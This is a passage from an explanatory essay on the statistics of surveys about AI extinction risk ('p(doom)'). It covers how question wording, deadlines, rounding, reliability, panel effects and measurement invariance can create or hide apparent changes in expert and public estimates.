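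The choice between HLMI and FAOL has a large effect on the estimated risk by a given date. The combined 2023 forecasts put the chance of HLMI by 2100 at a little under 80%, and the chance of FAOL at a little under 50%. If someone puts doom at 20% once such AI exists, their estimate of the risk by 2100 is just under 16% using the HLMI forecast and just under 10% using the FAOL forecast.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

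Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks how many years it will take to reach each one. It gives the other half three periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks for the probability by the end of each. In 2023, the forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents given probabilities and after 34 years among those given periods.

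Those figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, but the raw answers show the same pattern. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median respondent who was given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 20 years. The median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only after 40. For the researcher who puts doom at 20% given advanced AI, the 20-year risk is 10% using the first median and 6% using the second.

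Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. A survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, suggests one possible explanation for the gap between the methods. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own. Some people gave the probability by a fixed date, and others gave the year for a fixed probability. People who had to name a year couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts' respondents, however, could type any number. For a 90% chance of HLMI, their median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000, so a few people evidently typed enormous numbers to say "practically never". The missing "never" is therefore a weaker explanation for AI Impacts' gap.

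Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods (p = .882), but they tested the median forecasts from fitted curves. The raw answers for the end of the century do differ. Researchers given the date 2100 gave a median probability of 70%, while those given a probability of 90% gave a median year of 2100. This gap runs in the same direction as AI Impacts' gap. The effect's size probably varies with the subject and the dates offered, so we can't assume it will double the distance to every event.

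AI Impacts asks for a probability, not a year, in all its extinction questions. If the pattern for timelines carries over, this format makes extinction look further away than asking for a year would. AI Impacts could check by asking some researchers for the year by which the chance of extinction reaches 5%, although many would have to answer that it never does.

The timelines have shortened by more than the question format can explain. In 2023, even the later of the two HLMI dates was 34 years away, closer than the combined estimate of 37 years from both methods in 2022. Comparing fixed-year answers between survey waves takes some care because, as Adamczewski notes, "within 20 years" refers to different calendar years each time.

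### Ten per cent in a decade

In September 2026, several prominent people gave a probability or a date for AI killing everyone. Evan Hubinger put the probability above 10% within the next decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Jacob Coxon gave no probability, but wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

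Coxon's decade ends at the end of 2030, about four years from now, while Hubinger's ends in ten years. If Hubinger's 10% risk is spread evenly over his decade, about 4 percentage points of it fall before Coxon's deadline. Combining Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's deadline therefore more than doubles the risk for that period, giving a figure that neither man has stated.

The median in the latest AI Impacts survey is also 10%, but it has no deadline. A researcher at that median who ties catastrophe to HLMI should place roughly a quarter of the risk, or 2% to 3%, in the next ten years, because the 2024 HLMI dates are a few years earlier than those of 2023. Hubinger's figure is about four times as high, even though he was talking about everyone dying, a narrower outcome than the survey's extinction or disempowerment. If the researcher ties catastrophe to FAOL instead, the figure for the decade is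 below 1%.

Hubinger's number also can't be extended to match the survey, because it doesn't cover the risk after ten years. If he thinks the danger will be over by then, his answer without a deadline would be little more than 10%. If he thinks it will continue at the same yearly rate, his answer would be 54% by 2100 and approach 100% after that. An estimate without a deadline can't be converted to a ten-year risk either. Geoffrey Irving's 50%, which had no time limit, is compatible with any ten-year risk from zero to 50%.

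The same goes for one person's statements at different times. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% in June 2024 had no deadline, while his 10% in 2026 covers only ten years. Unless he thinks nearly all the danger falls within those ten years, he has become more worried, even though a chart of his stated p(doom) would show it steady or falling.

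## How can a fixed view look changed, or a changed view look fixed?

Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates are hard to compare because they have different deadlines. Two answers from the same survey respondent can be just as hard to compare even when the question stays the same, because they depend on how she reads it, how she rounds and how careful she is that day.

### One respondent, two waves

Suppose a researcher on a panel answers two surveys, two years apart. In the first, the question is about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline, and she thinks the risk is 8%.

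If the organisers reword the question between waves, a respondent's answer can change even though her view hasn't. The median answers to the general and control versions of AI Impacts' question were 5% and 10%, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds. If switching from the general version to the control version shifts her answer by the same amount, she could say 8% in the first wave and about 16% in the second without becoming more worried.

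Changing the question can also hide or reverse a real change. Suppose a run of alarming incidents doubles a respondent's estimate from 8% to 16%. If the second wave asks only about the next 20 years, and she thinks half the danger falls within them, she answers 8% again. If it asks only about extinction, which she considers a quarter of the danger, she answers 4%, and the organisers would report that her concern had halved.

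Comparing the two questionnaires can reveal those mistakes, but a change in how she reads the same question is harder to notice. Suppose that in the first wave her 8% covered extinction and a sudden takeover by AI. Since then, progress in safety research has persuaded her to halve that figure to 4%. She has always thought gradual disempowerment 4% likely, and after reading about it she now counts it as doom, so she answers 8% again. Such a response shift can hide a real fall as well as produce a false rise.

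Finally, suppose the question and her reading of it stay the same, but she rounds her answers to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. If her view moves from 7% to 8%, she writes 5% and then 10%. If it moves from 8% to 14%, she writes 10% both times. Her answers therefore change by 0.75 in log-odds when her view moves by 0.14, and don't change when it moves by 0.63.

| What happened between the waves | Her view | Her answers |
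|---|---|---|
| New wording | 8%, then 8% | 8%, then 16% |
| More worried, shorter deadline | 8%, then 16% | 8%, then 8% |
| Less worried, broader reading | 8%, then 4% | 8%, then 8% |
| Slightly more worried, rounds | 7%, then 8% | 5%, then 10% |
| Much more worried, rounds | 8%, then 14% | 10%, then 10% |

The "view" column uses the first wave's wording, deadline and interpretation throughout. Three rows show no change in the answers, and nobody could tell from those answers alone whether the person's view was really fixed.

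### Rounding habits change too

Her habit of using five numbers is a mild exaggeration. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines how people answered percentage questions in the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. It covers seven waves, from 2002 to 2014, and more than 50 questions on subjects such as health, inheritance and the stock market. On every question, about 93% or more of the answers were multiples of five.

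Based on the twelve questions asked in every wave, between a tenth and a fifth of respondents in each wave answered only 0, 50 or 100. Another 39% to 46% used only multiples of ten, and about another third used only multiples of five.

About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and about 5% did the reverse. This helps p(doom) surveys a little, since most of their answers lie near the bottom of the scale. People with more education also rounded less.

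Only 41% to 44% of respondents stayed in the same rounding category from one wave to the next, so analysts can't correct for rounding by assuming that each person always rounds the same way. Someone whose view is steady at 7% will write 10% if she rounds to tens, 5% if she rounds to fives, and 7% if she is being precise. Her answer could halve or double between waves even though her view hasn't changed.

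Giustinelli and colleagues emphasise the stability in these figures, since about 80% of respondents stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one. They also point out that their method exaggerates switching, because a single answer of 15% moves someone from "tens" to "fives".

They propose treating each answer as a range. If a person rounds to fives, an answer of 5% means something between 2.5% and 7.5%, and an answer of 10% means something between 7.5% and 12.5%. A recorded doubling from 5% to 10% could then be anything from almost no rise to a fivefold one. To find the right range, an analyst has to know the person's rounding habits. The Health and Retirement Study provides an average of 107 probability answers per respondent, while a survey that asks a new sample about extinction once or twice provides much less evidence of those habits.

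### How big must a change be?

Rounding is only one source of noise. Researchers usually measure all the noise together with test-retest reliability, r, which is the correlation between people's answers when they get the same item twice, close enough together that their views should not have changed. r is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if the second answers are unrelated to the first.

Reliability makes it possible to calculate how far one person's answer typically strays from her own average, the standard error of measurement (SEM). SD is the standard deviation of answers across people:

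SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

A change is the difference between two answers, and both contain noise, so the noise in a change is √2 times as large. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The smallest detectable change, the smallest one that noise would produce less than 5% of the time, is therefore

1.96 × √2 × SEM

If answers to a p(doom) question have an SD of 1.5 in log-odds and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error of measurement is 0.82 and the smallest detectable change is 2.28. A person who said 5% in one wave would then have to say about 34% or more, or about 0.5% or less, in the next before we could rule out noise with 95% confidence.

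These assumptions may be generous. Hanania's quartiles for the AI Impacts answers of December 2024 are 1% and 25%, which are 3.5 apart in log-odds. A normal distribution with those quartiles has an SD of about 2.6. With that SD and the same reliability, the person who said 5% would have to reach 73%. Reliability might be higher when the spread is wider, though, because the extra spread may be real disagreement rather than noise.

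A change in a group's average view is much easier to detect than a change in one person's, because random errors partly cancel. If a panel of 100 people answers in both waves, the smallest detectable change in their average is a tenth of the individual figure, or 0.23 in log-odds, which is enough to tell 5% from 6.2%. If the organisers recruit 100 new people for the second wave, differences between the two samples raise the figure to 0.42. They would then need about 333 people in each wave to match the panel. This comparison assumes that everyone's view moves by a similar amount. If some people become much more worried and others much less, the panel's advantage shrinks.

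Averaging more answers doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. If a new wording adds 0.75 to every answer, it adds 0.75 to the mean, whether 100 or 10,000 people respond. Test-retest reliability can't reveal this error either, because the correlation between people's first and second answers stays the same if all the second answers are higher by the same amount.

### How reliable are probability answers?

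The 0.7 is an assumption, but it is close to what economists have found for questions about people's own survival. De Bresser (2019), in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, used two surveys of the same representative panel of Dutch households, usually sent in the same month. Both asked how likely people were to live to ages such as 75 or 80, but one had them type a percentage and the other had them pick a number from 0 to 10. Half of the pairs were no more than a week apart.

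The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the respondents' sex and the age they were asked about. Only about a fifth of the paired answers were identical. When de Bresser allowed for the most rounding each answer could plausibly contain, 61% to 77% of the pairs were compatible with a single underlying belief. The gap between answers didn't depend on how many weeks had passed, and it was no smaller among people who reported the same state of health both times, so he attributes it to measurement error.

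With his figures, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of 37 to 48 percentage points. If a Dutchman put his chance of reaching 75 at 65%, his answer would have to fall below 30% before it alone was good evidence that he had become more pessimistic. Part of the disagreement comes from the two surveys' different scales, so asking the same item twice would probably give somewhat more consistent answers. For the oldest ages, the 0-to-10 scale produced averages about 10 percentage points higher than the typed percentages, although the correlations were much the same.

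De Bresser fitted a statistical model to all of each person's answers together. In that model, lasting differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that age, health and similar facts couldn't explain. Those differences correlated at 0.87 between the two surveys. People therefore seem to have settled views about their own survival, even though each answer is only a rough measure of them.

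Changes in one person's answers were less reliable than differences between people. Most of what differs between people is lasting, so subtracting one of a person's answers from another removes it but leaves the noise. If answers correlate at 0.7 when given two weeks apart and at 0.6 when given two years apart, noise makes up (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.6), or three quarters, of the variation in how much people's answers changed over the two years.

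*Household Stock Market Beliefs and Learning* (Kézdi and Willis, 2011) used a shorter gap. In the Health and Retirement Study, some people answered the same two stock market questions twice in one interview, about half an hour apart. Hardly anyone learns anything about the market in that time, so nearly all of the difference between the answers must be noise, and Kézdi and Willis used it to calibrate their model. They attribute the noise to respondents guessing at the probability their beliefs imply, because they have little time and no reward for being right.

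p(doom) answers could be more or less reliable than these. AI researchers have more education than the average Dutch household, and de Bresser's better-educated respondents were more consistent. But most people know something about their own health and how long their parents lived, whereas nobody has experience of AI catastrophe. Consistency also varied by subject within the same panel. About 98% of the Dutch respondents who answered every survival question gave logically consistent answers, compared with about 80% on questions about their retirement income.

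### Five hundred people and an argument about music

No published study appears to have asked AI researchers the same extinction question twice within a few weeks. The closest study is a 2024 experiment on the American public, which AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes as small and scrappy. Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked the same question again.

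In the main round, 65% of people gave the same answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. On average, the real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points. If the round had 500 participants, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so it isn't clear that the arguments had any effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. That shouldn't affect anybody's p(doom), yet people who read it changed their estimates in much the same way as people who read the other arguments. It was among the three arguments least effective at raising p(doom), but also among the three that people rated most compelling. One participant rated a genuine argument 4 out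 of 5 for compellingness and then cut their answer from 26% to 0%.

The input method also mattered. People changed their answers most with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They changed them about as often with buttons as with a text box, which surprised Grace, because some buttons covered ranges as wide as 5% to 25%, so a small change of mind should seldom have led anyone to choose a different button. People also gave much lower answers with buttons from the start, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made small numbers seem acceptable.

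An argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising p(doom). It cited expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. One reader of the post suggested that people may have moved toward the experts' number.

This is a poor substitute for a true retest. The second question came minutes after the first, so people could remember their first answer, which makes them less likely to change it. They had also just read something meant to change their minds, which may have led some to revise their answers. Still, about a third gave a new number, and nearly as many lowered their estimate as raised it. In a panel, these changes would look like real changes of view.

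### Extreme answers drift back

Noise also produces a pattern that is easy to mistake for persuasion. An answer far from the average is often extreme partly because of noise, which is unlikely to be as large in the same direction next time. Extreme answers therefore tend to move toward the average when researchers ask again, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a group's average is 10%, its answers have a reliability of 0.7, and nobody's view changes. On average, each person's second answer will be 70% as far from the group's average, in log-odds, as the first. People who first said 50% will average about 34% the second time, and people who first said 1% will average about 2%. Both sets of people will seem to have changed their views, although the average for the whole group is still 10%. A lecture given only to people who first answered 1% could therefore seem to double their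 estimates even if it had no effect.

Regression to the mean matters when someone sorts people by their first answer and then follows the groups. It isn't a problem for comparisons of whole samples, such as the AI Impacts medians. Anyone reporting that "sceptics are becoming more worried" needs to show that the sceptics' estimates rose by more than noise alone would explain. A simple precaution is to sort people by something other than their first answer, such as their answer to a different question in the same wave.

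### Being asked can change the next answer

In a panel, answering the first wave can affect people's answers in the second, an effect called panel conditioning. Some people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which hides real changes. Others start thinking about the subject because they were asked. Few researchers mention extinction when a survey lets them name their own worries, so for many the first wave may be the first time they have put a number on it. If they then read about the subject and settle on a different figure, their views have changed, but the views of the researchers they represent may not have.

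Organisers can check for conditioning, where answering earlier waves changes later answers, by adding new members in each wave. If people who have answered three times give a median of 12% and newcomers give 8%, conditioning may explain the difference. Dropout may also explain it, since people who find the subject silly are more likely to leave. Comparing the first-wave answers of those who stayed and those who left helps to separate the two effects. The AI Impacts surveys largely avoid conditioning because they draw a new sample each time. LEAP is more exposed to it because it surveys the same forecasters repeatedly.

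### The Harvard event

In March 2026, a Harvard audience answered the same question before and after a discussion of AI risk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, ran the survey with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they report it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares was also the speaker. He talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

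The question was AI Impacts' general question with an added instruction to "assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated averages by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range.

About 180 people came to the event. Of these, 129 answered beforehand, 113 answered afterwards and 89 answered both times. Among those 89, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 choosing a higher range than before, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

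Noise should move about as many people down as up. If noise were the only cause, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would come up about once in 8,500 such surveys. As a rough estimate, if noise explains all six decreases, it should also explain about six of the 29 increases. The other 23 people, about a quarter of the group, would then have raised their answers for some other reason.

The ranges make the size of the rise harder to judge. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which is given in the paper's abstract as a rise from 50% to 70%. That is three times the rise in the mean, and it happened because the median crossed the edge of a range. A change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as zero.

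The ranges are also coarse where most AI researchers' answers lie. Both 5% and 10% fall in the second range, so this scale would not have shown the doubling of the AI Impacts median between 2023 and 2024. This mattered less at Harvard, because more than half of the audience started at 40% or higher.

Comparing the same 89 people before and after avoids mixing changes of view with changes in who answered, which comparing all 129 earlier answers with all 113 later ones would have done. But 40 people answered only beforehand, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 was 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 among the 89. The 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely.

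Self-selection is a bigger problem for the level of the estimates than for the change, because the change compares the same people's answers at two times. But a less interested audience might have changed its estimates less, or not at all.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people felt expected to change their estimates. They had just spent an hour with a speaker arguing for a high number when they saw the same question again. Kestin and Soares note that anonymity reduces this pressure, but it doesn't remove it. They argue that people were truly updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29). A persuasive atmosphere might also produce that correlation, though noise wouldn't. The survey had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk on another subject, and the music argument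 shows why one is useful. The 24 people who answered only afterwards could have given a hint about whether answering beforehand made a difference, but the group was small and may have differed in other ways, such as by arriving late.

Some of the rise may also come from people reading the question differently. At the start, a hurried person might miss the instruction about unimpeded companies and give an overall estimate. After an hour discussing what happens if nobody intervenes, the same person might follow the instruction and give a higher number without having changed their view of either the overall or the conditional probability.

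How much people moved depended on how much they said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and raised their estimate. This pattern would make sense if the event gave newcomers information that others already had. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain it, because the groups started with similar estimates. The figures for experts come from two people, and Kestin and Soares call this evidence weak.

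However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known only a little, while people who were unmoved may have felt that they already knew what it covered. In that case, the change of mind would partly explain the reported familiarity. Asking about familiarity before the talk would have ruled this out.

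## What would measurement invariance across survey waves require?

A repeated survey can detect a change in views only if the same view produces the same answers in every wave, apart from chance. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and have standard tests for it. The tests require the same respondents in each wave to answer several questions about the same thing, but p(doom) surveys rarely ask more than one or two.

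Formally, a question is invariant if

P(answer | view, wave) = P(answer | view)

where the bar means "given". Take all the researchers who think the risk is 8%. Some write 5%, more write 10% and a few write 8%. If the question is invariant, someone with that view is as likely to write each of those numbers in 2026 as in 2023. Noise is allowed, provided it is the same noise in both years. The average answers don't have to match either. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that invariance makes scores comparable and doesn't make them equal.

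Researchers often compare waves without testing for invariance, which can mislead them. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a 2016 study by Fried and colleagues in which several widely used depression scales failed such a test. The questions' relationships to depression and to each other changed over time, so a fall in a patient's total score could partly reflect a change in how the scale worked.

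### Intercepts and loadings

The usual test is based on the factor model, which adds one term to the simple sum of item effect, view and noise:

answer = intercept + loading × view + error

For p(doom), it makes sense to express both the answer and the view in log-odds. The intercept raises or lowers everyone's answer by the same amount. The loading is how far the answer moves when the view moves by one unit. The simple sum fixed the loading at 1, but it can be lower if a question pulls answers towards the middle of the scale. With an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.75, someone whose view is 5% would answer 9.9%, and someone whose view is 90% would answer 84%.

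Researchers test for invariance in stages, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be the same in every wave | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the view | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the view relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average views |
| Strict | Also the amount of error | Average views, and average answers in categories |

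Metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships across waves because a change in an intercept shifts every answer by the same amount. If a new wording adds 0.75 to every answer, the gap between older and younger researchers stays the same, but the average is 0.75 too high. Any claim that researchers have become more worried therefore requires scalar invariance for at least some of the questions.

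Most applied studies don't test strict invariance, and Leitgöb and colleagues say it doesn't directly affect whether average views are comparable. It matters more when people choose from a few options, or answer as if they did. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that the usual belief that scalar invariance is sufficient is only partly true for such answers.

Suppose the average view of p(doom) is 5%, and people write 10% or more whenever the figure in their head that day is above 7.5%. If those figures have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds, 33% of people will write at least 10%. If people answer more carelessly in the next wave and the standard deviation rises to 1.5, 39% will. The share rises even though people's views, the intercept, the loading and the cutoff are all unchanged.

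### Where a doubling can come from

Averaging the factor model over everyone in a wave removes the error, which is zero on average:

average answer = intercept + loading × average view

Subtracting the first wave from the second gives, if the loading stays the same,

observed change = loading × real change + change of intercept

The median answer to AI Impacts' general question rose from 5% to 10%, a change of 0.75 in log-odds. The formula also works for medians if views and errors are distributed symmetrically. If AI Impacts had instead switched from the general version to the control version between waves, the whole 0.75 could have been a change in intercept, because in 2023 randomly assigned groups gave median answers of 5% to the general version and 10% to the control version. Newspapers would compare these medians, although the real difference in intercepts is probably smaller because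 medians jump between round numbers.

A change in the loading adds a third term:

observed change = loading × real change + change of intercept + change of loading × average view in the second wave

A change in the loading can also nearly double an answer. If the average view stays at 5% and the loading falls from 1 to 0.75, the last term is −0.25 × −2.94, or 0.74. The median would rise from 5% to 9.9%, while answers above 50% would fall. When low answers rise and high answers fall between waves, respondents may therefore be drifting towards the middle of the scale rather than reaching agreement.

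The first term is the real change, and the other two correspond to kinds of response shift. In a scheme by Frans Oort, which Leitgöb and colleagues explain, a change of intercept reflects recalibration and a change of loading reflects reprioritization. Reconceptualization has no term in the formula, because it changes which questions measure the view. The formula picks up a response shift only if many people shift in the same direction. If half the respondents broaden their idea of doom and the other half narrow it, the intercept may not change. The split between the intercept and loading terms depends on which view researchers set as zero, but the sum of the two terms doesn't.

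### Why one question can't be tested

A survey with a single p(doom) question provides an average and a spread of answers in each wave, or four numbers over two waves. The factor model has five unknowns per wave: the intercept, the loading, the amount of error, the average view and the spread of views. Choosing a unit and a zero point for the view fixes two of these ten unknowns, which leaves eight to estimate from four numbers. More respondents would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't add a fifth. A panel would add a fifth number, the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, but it would also add an unknown, the correlation between their views.

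As a result, very different explanations fit the same data equally well. Each row below assumes a loading of 1 and a median answer that rises from 5% to 10%.

| What happened | Change of intercept | Real change | View in the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers switched to a wording that draws higher answers | 0.75 | 0 | 5% |
| Researchers became more worried | 0 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Researchers became more worried but read "doom" more narrowly | −0.25 | 1.00 | 12.5% |
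| Researchers became less worried but read "doom" more broadly | 1.00 | −0.25 | 3.9% |

Keeping the wording identical rules out the first row, but the last two are still possible. It is probably reasonable to assume that researchers interpreted the AI Impacts question in much the same way in 2023 and 2024, but this is a judgement about the researchers and their reading habits, and their answers to the question can't confirm it.

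A split-ballot experiment gets around the problem for a change of wording, but nobody can randomly assign respondents to 2023 or 2026.

### What other questions add

Researchers can test for invariance when a survey asks several questions about the same underlying view, because a real change in that view should move the answers to all of them. *Take-Home Message*, from a set of teaching notes on the method, gives a minimum of three questions for each thing being measured. With three, the averages, spreads and correlations in one wave supply nine numbers for nine unknowns, so the model fits perfectly whatever the data. Over two waves, requiring equal loadings leaves two numbers to spare, and requiring equal intercepts leaves two more. Researchers use these spare numbers to check the model. Testing whether a single view explains the answers in one wave takes four questions.

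Suppose a survey asks four questions, each with a loading of 1: AI Impacts' general question, and questions about fewer than 5,000 people surviving, a tenth of humanity dying, and AI seizing power. Between waves, the average answer to the general question rises by 0.75 in log-odds, while the others rise by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. If researchers' underlying concern had risen by 0.75, the other three answers should have risen by about that much too. A simpler explanation is that concern rose by 0.10 and the general question's intercept rose by 0.65, perhaps because more people now count gradual disempowerment as doom.

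In that analysis, the other three questions are anchor items, which link the waves because they work the same way in both. The general question stays in the survey but has a different intercept in each wave, which is called partial invariance. A common rule is that two questions with stable loadings and intercepts are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found this insufficient and a more detailed 2019 simulation that found it adequate under various conditions.

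The method depends on choosing the right anchors. If two of the four answers rise by 0.75 and two stay the same, the data fit two explanations equally well: views rose but two questions stopped detecting the change, or views stayed the same but two questions began to work differently. AI Impacts' data contain a smaller version of this problem. Between 2022 and 2023, the average answer fell on the five-outcome question but barely changed on the general one. Either at least one question began to work differently or the two never measured quite the same view, but two questions aren't enough to tell which.

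Anchors also can't reveal a drift that affects every question equally. Suppose that after months of headlines about p(doom), 10% becomes a respectable answer for a researcher, and everyone's answers to all four questions rise by 0.5. This would appear in the model as a real change in views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's probability estimates rose after the event, and so did their agreement that AI risk should be a global priority (p = 0.004). The second result makes it less likely that people had simply come to read the probability question differently. But both answers would also have risen if people felt expected to show more concern.

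If survey organisers reword a question between waves, they can no longer use it as an anchor for comparing those waves. *Validity and measurement invariance of the Unified Multidimensional Calling Scale (UMCS)* describes a survey of students' sense of vocation in which researchers changed seven questions after the first wave. When they tested invariance over three waves, they had to treat those seven as missing from the first. Three of the seven measured "identity", one part of the scale, so that part was missing entirely from the first wave.

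### How the tests work

Researchers start with a configural model, in which the same questions measure the view in each wave but the loadings and intercepts are free to differ. They then set the loadings equal across waves and check how much worse the model fits. If it fits about as well, they do the same with the intercepts.

The oldest measure of fit is the chi-square, which grows as the averages and correlations in the data depart from those the model predicts. Researchers compare its increase from one model to the next with the increase chance would produce, given the number of constraints added. In the vocation study of 434 students, forcing the main loadings to be equal added 25 constraints and raised the chi-square by 34.4. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 10% of the time, so the test did not reject equal loadings.

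In a large sample, a trivial difference can fail this test. Many researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which the questions are unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and a fall of more than about 0.01 counts as a failure. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) traces this rule to a 2007 paper by Fang Fang Chen, who also proposed that the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) shouldn't rise by more than 0.015.

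If strict invariance fails, researchers can use approximate invariance, which assumes that the difference between two intercepts is close to zero, for example with a standard deviation of 0.1, rather than exactly zero. This works well for many groups with small differences that cancel out, such as dozens of countries. When one question has shifted a lot, the method pulls its intercept towards the average and distorts the others, so it would be a poor choice for two waves and a reworded question.

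### A few hundred experts who like round numbers

A few hundred respondents are enough to detect a large drift. Suppose 300 people answer two questions in each wave, with the SD of 1.5 and reliability of 0.7 used earlier. If both questions have a loading of 1, subtracting one answer from the other cancels the person's view and leaves only error, with an SD of 1.16. A drift of 0.27 in one question, equivalent to a move from 5% to 6.4%, would then be detected about 80% of the time. With 59 people, as in the summit survey, the drift would have to be 0.60 to be detected as often, equivalent to a move from 5% to 8.7%.

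These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for answers as skewed and rounded as p(doom) estimates. Converting the answers to log-odds reduces the skew, but log-odds are undefined at 0%. Replacing 0% with 0.1% gives a log-odds of −6.9, while replacing it with 0.5% gives −5.3. If one respondent in ten writes 0%, this choice alone moves the average by 0.16, more than half the smallest drift that the test can detect with 300 people.

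Another option is to treat the answers as ordered categories, such as "1%", "5%" and "10%". The model then replaces each intercept with a series of cutoffs between adjacent categories, and these cutoffs must be the same in every wave. This suits round numbers better but adds unknowns to estimate, and a survey of 300 people may have only a handful of answers in the top categories. The cutoffs may also move, since people's rounding habits change between waves.

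Scalar invariance allows comparisons of group averages, but Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that comparing individuals' test scores also requires the groups to have the same average view and the same reliability. Suppose that reliability is 0.7 and the average view rises from 5% to 10%. A researcher who writes 10% in the first wave is unusually worried, but part of the difference from the average is probably noise, so the best estimate of her view is 8.2%. The best estimate for a researcher who writes 10% in the second wave is 10%. The same answer therefore indicates slightly different views, even though the question works perfectly in both waves.

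### Is p(doom) one underlying view?

Researchers developed factor models for traits like intelligence that no single question can capture. In these models, the answers are effects of an underlying trait and the questions are more or less interchangeable, so dropping one arithmetic problem from a test doesn't change the trait being measured.

Other measures work the opposite way. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up the beer, wine and spirits people drink without assuming that beer drinkers also like wine, because the drinks make up the total. Bratt calls these formative measures. Questions that make up a total have no reason to rise and fall together. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2015) defends a version of formative measurement and points out that it has serious consequences for factor analysis and the usual theory of reliability.

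P(doom) looks more like the alcohol total. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is the probability of extinction plus that of disempowerment without extinction. Take the woman who puts extinction at 3%, disempowerment without mass deaths at 7%, and other extreme harms at 5%. If she raises only the disempowerment figure, to 14%, her answers change as follows:

| Question | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
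|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 17% | 0.61 |
| "Extremely bad" | 15% | 22% | 0.47 |

If a whole sample did this, a test with these three questions would fail even though every question worked properly and people had changed one of their beliefs. The analyst might then wrongly report that the questions had drifted. Shorter timelines would cause the same problem for questions that differ only in their deadline, because they raise the near-term answers most.

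Researchers can also treat a p(doom) answer as a direct report of one number, with no hidden trait behind it. The intercept is then 0 and the loading 1 by definition. This avoids the factor model, but it assumes that people round the same way and read "disempowerment" the same way every year.

Coherence checks may be more useful than factor models for questions of this kind. Without assuming a normal distribution or a latent trait, an organiser can count how many people in each wave give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one, or an earlier deadline a higher probability than a later one. If the count rises, people may be reading at least one of the questions differently or answering less carefully.

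These checks require the same people to answer both questions. They can't be run on AI Impacts' direct questions, because each respondent sees only one version. The LEAP panel asks the same people about 2050 and 2100, so it could report the count. But a low count doesn't prove invariance. If a researcher starts to include gradual disempowerment in every answer that allows it, her estimates may double and still be coherent with each other.

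### Do comparisons need invariance at all?

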